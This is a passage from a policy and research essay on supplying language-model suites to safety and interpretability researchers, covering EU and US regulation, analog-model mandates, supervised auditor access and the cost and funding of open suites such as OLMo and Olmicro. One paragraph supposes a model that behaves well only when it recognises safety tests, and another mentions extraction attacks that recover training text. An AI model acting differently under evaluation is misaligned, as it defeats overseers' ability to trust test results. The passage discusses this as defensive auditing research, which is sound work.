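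Thinking Machines Lab proposes widening access in stages, such as monitored use through a service, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, and releasing the weights openly once the evidence supports it. Researchers can measure a model's behaviour by prompting it through a service, and hosted fine-tuning is enough for experiments like those of Betley and colleagues on GPT-4o. Neither form of access lets them record the model's internal activity or study its original training. A staged release would therefore delay interpretability research the most, unless the developer gives some researchers the weights or checkpoints earlier.

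### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has imposed duties on organisations that provide general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Which duties a developer has depends largely on how much computation was used to train its model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that can generate text generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk.

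| Model | Approximate training operations | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 2.2 × 10²² | Below the general-purpose threshold |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 8.6 × 10²² | Just below it |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.6 × 10²³ | General-purpose, with lighter duties if open source |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, with lighter duties if open source |
| A model above 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk, with full duties even if open source |

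The lower threshold is not a comfortable margin for suites. Another 0.9 trillion tokens of training would have taken Olmicro's largest model over it.

The EU AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. It lifts both duties for models released under a free and open-source licence if the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. Developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there for these models. They must all still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft.

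Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not count as open source if it limits use to research or requires some companies to obtain a separate commercial licence. Lambert notes that the licence for Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, places the second requirement on large companies that sell access to the model. Under the same rule, a cautious developer that released a suite above the threshold for research only would not qualify for the exemption.

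The Act separately excludes models developed solely for scientific research. This exclusion may not cover a public suite such as Pythia, because anyone can download the models and use them in a product. It probably applies mainly to models that stay within a research project.

The Act gives developers little reason to publish data or checkpoints. A company can obtain the open-source exemption by releasing weights, some basic information and a summary of its training data. Ai2 also releases the data itself and every stage of training, but gets no further relief for doing so. Publishing the full data may carry more legal risk than publishing a summary, because copyright holders can search the text for their work. The Pile, Pythia's training data, included a collection of pirated books called Books3. The collection's host took it down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish rights group.

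### US policy

US federal policy has mostly favoured open weights. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them, because it found too little evidence about their marginal risk. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models. Unusually for a policy document, it also mentioned that rigorous academic research often needs both weights and training data. However, the plan is not law and gives developers no legal benefit for publishing data.

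The debate changed in July 2026 with the release of Kimi K3, which nearly matched US frontier models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios, the administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories for allegedly distilling US models. Amodei refers to reports that officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open weights. He opposed the ban, arguing that legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

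Such a ban would also have affected safety research. Many researchers rely on the Chinese Qwen models, and Goodfire studied neurons in them. A rule aimed only at companies might have spared universities but not a firm like Goodfire. It would have covered a small Qwen model as well as Kimi K3, although their risks are very different.

No general federal ban on releasing weights followed, and in October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* still described American open releases as voluntary. The think tank proposes giving laboratories an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. These releases would give interpretability researchers newer models to examine, but the proposal concerns weights, so it would do little for research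 on training.

The US government has restricted particular closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The Next Web calls the licence requirement the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips.

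Anthropic responded that the order was disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability in question. This argument resembled the marginal-risk case for open weights. The Next Web points out that the companies behind the July letter reasoned similarly.

Export controls are poorly suited to open models. US export rules generally do not cover freely available public information, and Khawam stresses that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. An order that names a model before its release could be more effective, since a developer can't check the nationality of everyone who downloads a public file, but such an order is unlikely for small suites.

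As enacted in 2025, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether open or closed, and requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Every existing open suite is far below that threshold. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 are also below it, even though some of them advanced the frontier. A threshold based on compute reliably exempts small suites, but it becomes a worse measure of danger as training methods improve.

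### What the rules reward

The table shows how each rule or proposal would treat a small research suite, and whether it gives a developer any advantage for publishing more than weights.

| Rule or proposal | Treatment of a small research suite | Advantage for publishing data and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly exempt, through the compute threshold | Makes the required data summary easier to write |
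| California's SB 53 | Exempt, through the compute threshold | None |
| US export order of June 2026 | Not covered, since it named two closed models | None |
| DeepSeek's policy | Lowest tier | None |
| Anthropic's proposed tests | Exempt as less capable | None |
| Manhattan Institute's proposal | Outside its main purpose | None |

Current rules pose little danger to small suites, except for broad measures such as a ban by country of origin. The more serious problem is that developers pay for openness but get no regulatory benefit from it. Storing thousands of checkpoints, documenting the data and answering copyright complaints take money and staff time, while posting only the final weights costs little and receives the same legal treatment.

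Lawmakers could change this without relaxing any safety requirement. For models below the level at which dangerous abilities appear, they could make the lightest duties conditional on a fuller training record. Above that level, documentation should not count in favour of public release, because good records do not make a dangerous model safer to download. A developer could still give the records to regulators or selected researchers.

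## Ways to supply model suites to researchers

Legal incentives to document models help only if someone trains suitable models. Frontier developers could publish smaller models from the same families as their large ones, or let selected researchers work on the large models under supervision. Non-profit and public institutions could train whole suites openly, as EleutherAI and Ai2 do.

| | Analog models | Restricted access | Funded open suites |
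|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers receive | Final weights of one small model | Use of the frontier model, but no copy of it | Weights, data, code and checkpoints at several sizes |
| Who pays | The frontier developer | The developer and the auditor's funders | Taxpayers, donors and chip companies |
| What leaks | Clues to the large model's data, design and size | Little, if security holds | Everything, on purpose |
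| Best suited to asking | Whether a tool works on one company's recipe | Whether one particular model is safe | How size and training produce a behaviour |

### Analog models

Upadhyay and colleagues want to require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to also release a smaller analog model. The analog would have 0.5–5% as many parameters as the large model, a similar architecture, and identical training data and objectives. It would be post-trained by distillation from the large model. The developer would have one to three months after deployment to publish the weights under a permissive licence, with a general description of the data and the training scripts or equivalent documentation. Releases would be voluntary in the first year. After that, regulators could fine developers that did not comply or suspend their future releases.

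A "small" analog of a trillion-parameter model could have anywhere from 5 billion to 50 billion parameters. An outsider who sees an 8B analog can infer only that the large model has between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion, and the proposal counts this uncertainty as protection for the developer. The terms don't specify how to count the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each token.

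It is less clear what "identical training data" means. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8B analog would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model. Most of that pays for 5,700 GPU-hours of training from scratch. Ettinger and colleagues report that OLMo 3 7B trained at about 7,700 tokens per second on each H100 processor. At that speed, the budget would cover

5,700 hours × 3,600 seconds × 7,700 tokens ≈ 158 billion tokens

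This is less than 3% of the 5.93 trillion tokens that OLMo 3 7B was pretrained on, so the budget would cover only a sample of a frontier model's data.

The compute used to train OLMo 3 7B gives a better estimate of the cost. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts its base training at 246,513 GPU-hours, including a first round of fine-tuning. At the proposal's price of $12.29 per hour, that is about $3 million, or 3% of a $100 million frontier run. A large company could still afford this, so the error weakens the claim that analogs cost almost nothing, but not the case for requiring them.

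The distillation requirement is a bigger problem for research. A distilled analog doesn't go through the reinforcement learning that shaped the large model, so researchers can't use it to study what that training did. Szablewski and colleagues found that distillation can also hide a model's quirks from interpretability tools. A developer could avoid both problems by releasing two small models, one distilled and one put through every stage of the large model's training.

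Even then, researchers would lack most of what makes a suite useful. The required release includes no checkpoints, data order or training text, and one model size is enough to comply. Researchers could use an analog to test whether a steering method or a set of sparse autoencoders works on models trained with a company's private recipe, but not to find out when a behaviour formed or what text caused it.

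Developers have reason to worry about trade secrets. The weights would reveal the analog's architecture, which must resemble the large model's. Outsiders could also prompt the analog without limit to recover passages from its training text, which might expose a valuable source or help a copyright holder sue. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024) uses several sizes and checkpoints of Pythia to simulate attackers who can query more than one version of a model. An analog would give attackers a second version of a closed model to query, although small models memorise less than large ones.

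Distillation by rivals seems a weaker objection. A competitor could copy the analog or train on its full output probabilities, but it can already buy answers from the much stronger large model. The analog would help a competitor most where the developer hides the large model's probabilities or blocks suspicious customers.

Upadhyay and colleagues also argue that analogs would not take customers from the large models. They cite Meta, which they say saw no measurable loss of revenue after releasing Llama, but this is poor evidence because the Llama models were Meta's leading models at the time, not small relatives of a closed product. A better reason to expect little loss is that few customers who pay for a frontier model would accept one a twentieth of its size.

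The remaining objection is about fidelity, because there is still limited evidence that findings carry over from small models to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues leave tests of fidelity to future work, but a mandate would need them from the start. Otherwise, a developer could comply with a model that has little in common with its flagship. A regulator would also need to inspect the private training data to confirm that both models were trained on it.

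Frontier developers already train series of small models to forecast the loss of a large run, and these may be better than an analog. Sharing a few of them would give researchers several sizes from one recipe with little extra training. They would reveal more about the recipe than a single analog would, so they are better suited to supervised access than to public release.

### Restricted access to frontier models

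Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers to find out what access to models they needed. They divide access into five kinds: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and information about how the developer made it. The last kind includes training data, checkpoints and "model families" (related models that differ systematically in size or fine-tuning).

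Limited access led some researchers to drop projects on behaviours that only the most capable models show. Others could observe a behaviour but couldn't explain it, because they didn't know enough about the model's training. Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a "research API" that gives trusted researchers output probabilities, fine-tuning, clear information about each model, and continued access to old versions. They also want the API to offer model families, which would amount to a private suite.

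Their list of core features leaves out inspecting and modifying a model's internals, although they find that interpretability research often needs both. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model through a controlled system but can't copy its weights. This allows fine-tuning, attacks that use the model's gradients, and interpretability work. To protect the weights, they suggest technical controls, secure rooms and legal agreements like those that auditors in other industries sign.

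Auditors also need access to the data, code, documentation and internal test results, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. An auditor with full access to only the weights could find a dangerous ability and still be unable to trace it to a dataset or a decision by the developer.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them. With de facto white-box access, the auditor can look for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates tests from ordinary use, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. This tests the model that people use, which is not possible with a suite. The auditor can report the conclusion to a regulator while keeping the details confidential.

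Supervised access is much less useful for open-ended replication. A group that doubts a result may want to try different prompts, a new analysis or a model trained on other text, and it would need the developer's permission for each. The developer decides who gets access, may restrict what they publish, and can retire the model. By contrast, nobody can withdraw researchers' copies of Pythia. Many questions about causes also require rerunning pretraining, which no developer is likely to let outsiders do for a frontier model.

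Most existing schemes give evaluators access closer to sampling than to full internal access. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do, but its published results describe the model's behaviour. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

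The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, convened a taskforce of developers, evaluators and security specialists on this problem. Its report, RUSI (2026), covers access to closed models before and after deployment for evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not government regulators. In the United States, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation". The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

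### Public and philanthropic funding

The largest known grant for fully open models went to Ai2. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) committed $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million to a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), which comes to about $30 million a year for five years. Only part of this can go to language model suites, because the money also has to fund image and video models, applications in fields such as materials science and biology, and teams at four universities.

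Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced in May that the project's computing cluster was running. It credits OMAI with supporting several models that interpret images and video, as well as Olmo Hybrid, the design that Olmicro builds on.

EleutherAI achieved a great deal with much less. Repeating Pythia would cost about $400,000. The group has since worked with others on repeated training runs and models trained on filtered data. Stanford's Marin project has released fully open models at 8B and 32B. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre developed Apertus at 8B and 70B and trained it on a public supercomputer. Governments can therefore support open models with computing time as well as money.

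Marin and Apertus are more useful as strong models with public data than as suites, because each has only two main sizes. They also score lower than OLMo 3 in mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues report averages of 61.9 for OLMo 3 32B, 49.3 for Marin 32B and 39.7 for Apertus 70B. LLM360's K2-V2, a fully open 70B model, scores higher, at 72.9.

### What a suite costs

According to Ai2, pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one machine with eight NVIDIA B300 processors, and training the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines:

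- 275M: 8 processors × 24 hours ≈ 190 GPU-hours
- 2.7B: 16 × 8 processors × 168 hours ≈ 21,500 GPU-hours

If training time rises smoothly between these sizes, the 450M, 810M and 1.4B models would take roughly 530, 1,800 and 5,500 GPU-hours. The whole suite would take about 29,500 GPU-hours, nearly three-quarters of them for the largest model. The table prices these hours at $2 per H100-hour, as Ettinger and colleagues assume, and at an invented $5 per hour for the newer B300. The OLMo 3 figures come from Morrison and colleagues.

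| Training | Processor | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 275M | B300 | 190 | $1,000 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | B300 | 21,500 | $108,000 |
| All five Olmicro models | B300 | 29,500 | $148,000 |
| OLMo 3 7B base | H100 | 246,513 | $490,000 |
| OLMo 3 32B base | H100 | 1,120,912 | $2.2 million |
| All of OLMo 3, including experiments | H100 | 8.34 million | $16.7 million |

The 32B base model took 52 times as many GPU-hours as Olmicro 2.7B but about 13 times as many operations, because each B300 used for Olmicro did roughly four times as much work per hour. Ettinger and colleagues reserved 1,024 H100s for 56 days to train and evaluate the first 32B Think model, which would cost $2.75 million at their price.

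The cost of the final runs understates the total, as the last row of the table shows. Morrison and colleagues found that 82.2% of OLMo 3's GPU-hours went to experiments, failed runs and the search for good settings. The share was lower for pretraining, at 68.5%. If Olmicro needed the same proportion, it would use about 94,000 GPU-hours in total, including its five final runs, and cost nearly half a million dollars at the invented price. These figures exclude salaries, and Ai2 used another 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different type of processor to generate OLMo 3's synthetic training data.

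Ai2 argues that open development makes this spending go further because other groups can learn from its experiments instead of repeating them, though this is true only of the experiments it publishes. Ai2 released some shorter architecture tests with Olmicro, which is more than most developers do.

University groups can train a single small model themselves. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) estimates that a machine with eight H100s, costing about $250,000, could train Pythia 1B in four days, while one with eight consumer graphics cards, costing about $40,000, would take 30 days. *Puro-2B* (2026) puts the cost of training a 2B model on consumer cards below $5,090. But if every group trained its own model, their results would be hard to compare, whereas a shared suite paid for by a funder would give them a common reference.

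### How secure the supply is

Because so few organisations make suites, a change at one of them can affect the whole field. Ali Farhadi left his post as Ai2's chief executive in March 2026. The board chair, Bill Hilf, told the news site GeekWire that the cost of open research on the largest models was "extraordinary" and hard for a non-profit to bear. He also said that Ai2's 2026 programmes were fully funded and that the OMAI grant was unaffected.

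GeekWire reported that at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft by May, including the core of the OLMo team. Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo's post-training, had left by early June. Lambert and six of the people GeekWire named were among the 30 core contributors listed in the OLMo 3 paper, so the project lost nearly a quarter of that group within months.

The departures coincided with a change in funding. Ai2's main backer, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen, now funds specific proposals instead of an annual budget. A small suite should be easy to propose because it has a clear cost and product. Maintaining an old suite may be harder to fund, even though researchers depend on it.

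Ai2 replied that it had seen "a small number of departures" and that its mission had not changed. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team, had already returned to lead its research. In *Farewell Ai2*, posted on Interconnects, Lambert expects the institute's research culture to survive what he calls a "rebuild", but warns that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been and are falling further behind.

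Ai2 has clearly continued the OLMo project since then, which answers part of this concern. It published new OLMo research in June. In October, Ai2 (2026) reported that it was pretraining the next OLMo, a mixture-of-experts model, and had released the software for training such models. It released Olmicro on 30 November, but Olmicro contains only small base models, and Ai2 has not yet released the new large one. Lambert's warning about post-training therefore still applies.

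NVIDIA provides about half of OMAI's funding, and the project's cluster runs on NVIDIA processors. This support strengthens the supply of model suites but makes it more dependent on one company. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to support open research, because it sells more processors when more organisations train models. However, it also develops its own Nemotron models, and its priorities could change after the grant ends. If NVIDIA did not renew its share, the NSF would have to roughly double its $75 million to keep the same budget.

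Researchers are less likely to lose access to existing suites than to future ones, because anyone can keep a copy of a suite that has been released. Google also repeated OLMo 3 7B's training, which shows that another organisation can follow a well-documented recipe. Training data is more likely to become unavailable, as happened when the Pile's Books3 collection was removed. Funders could reduce this risk cheaply by paying several libraries or universities to store each suite's data and checkpoints.

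### What a useful release should contain

No suite yet combines all the features in this table.

| Feature | What to release | Study it would make possible | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several seeds | Ten runs of each small model and a few of the largest | How often an unwanted trait appears by chance | PolyPythias, up to 410M |
| Early checkpoints | Steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 100 steps to 3,000 | Whether the readout develops early under a modern recipe | Pythia |
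| Data order | A script that rebuilds any batch | Whether a model forgets early text after mid-training | Pythia |
| Post-training stages | Every size after each stage | Which stage makes a model recognise safety tests | OLMo 3, at two sizes |
| Matched data variants | Models that differ only in one kind of text | Whether text about AI affects larger models more | DataDecide and Hubble |

Developers can keep the compute for extra seeds manageable by concentrating on the smaller sizes. Nine more runs of Olmicro's three smallest models would take about 22,700 GPU-hours, only slightly more than training the 2.7B model once. The 810M model is twice the size of the largest in PolyPythias and trained on far more text, so researchers could use these runs to measure how much results vary by chance in models that can answer multiple-choice questions. Such measurements would have helped Tice and colleagues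 judge whether the smaller differences they found were due to chance.

Saving early checkpoints takes even fewer resources, because it requires storage but no extra training. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of Olmicro 2.7B's weights takes 5.4 gigabytes, so the 32 checkpoints in the table that Ai2 did not save would take about 173 gigabytes. He and colleagues could not use OLMo 3 because it lacked early checkpoints, and developers can't fully recover them after a run has ended.

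The data order is also easy to publish if the developer records it. Researchers could use it to repeat the work of Lesci and colleagues on a model with several base stages. Olmicro's mid-training and context extension, for example, may erase some of what a model memorised in pretraining. This study would need the data order for every stage.

Post-training is the most expensive part of a suite to develop. The final preference training and reinforcement learning of OLMo 3 32B Think took 96,561 GPU-hours, about 9% of the compute used for its base model, but experiments used over 90% of all post-training compute. A suite could avoid most of these experiments by reusing a published recipe at every size. Developers should also include runs that apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Interconnects notes that OLMo 3's four such series let researchers study how reasoning examples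 in mid-training affect the results of later reinforcement learning.

Without matched data variants, researchers have to compare models that differ in more than their data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the effect of data by comparing LLM360's Amber, trained mainly on ordinary language, with Crystal, trained on more code. Crystal also went through separate training phases, which could instead explain a difference between the two.

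Small variants take so little compute that a developer can train many of them. *LinMix* (2026) reports that training a 1B model on 32 billion tokens took 233 GPU-hours, and that training more than 3,000 models of 30M parameters took about 700 GPU-hours in total. For a safety study, a developer could retrain Olmicro's three smallest models without any text about AI in about 2,500 GPU-hours, an eighth of the compute for the 2.7B run. If removing that text had a steadily larger effect from 275M to 810M, a funder would have good reason to pay for the same comparison at 2.7B.
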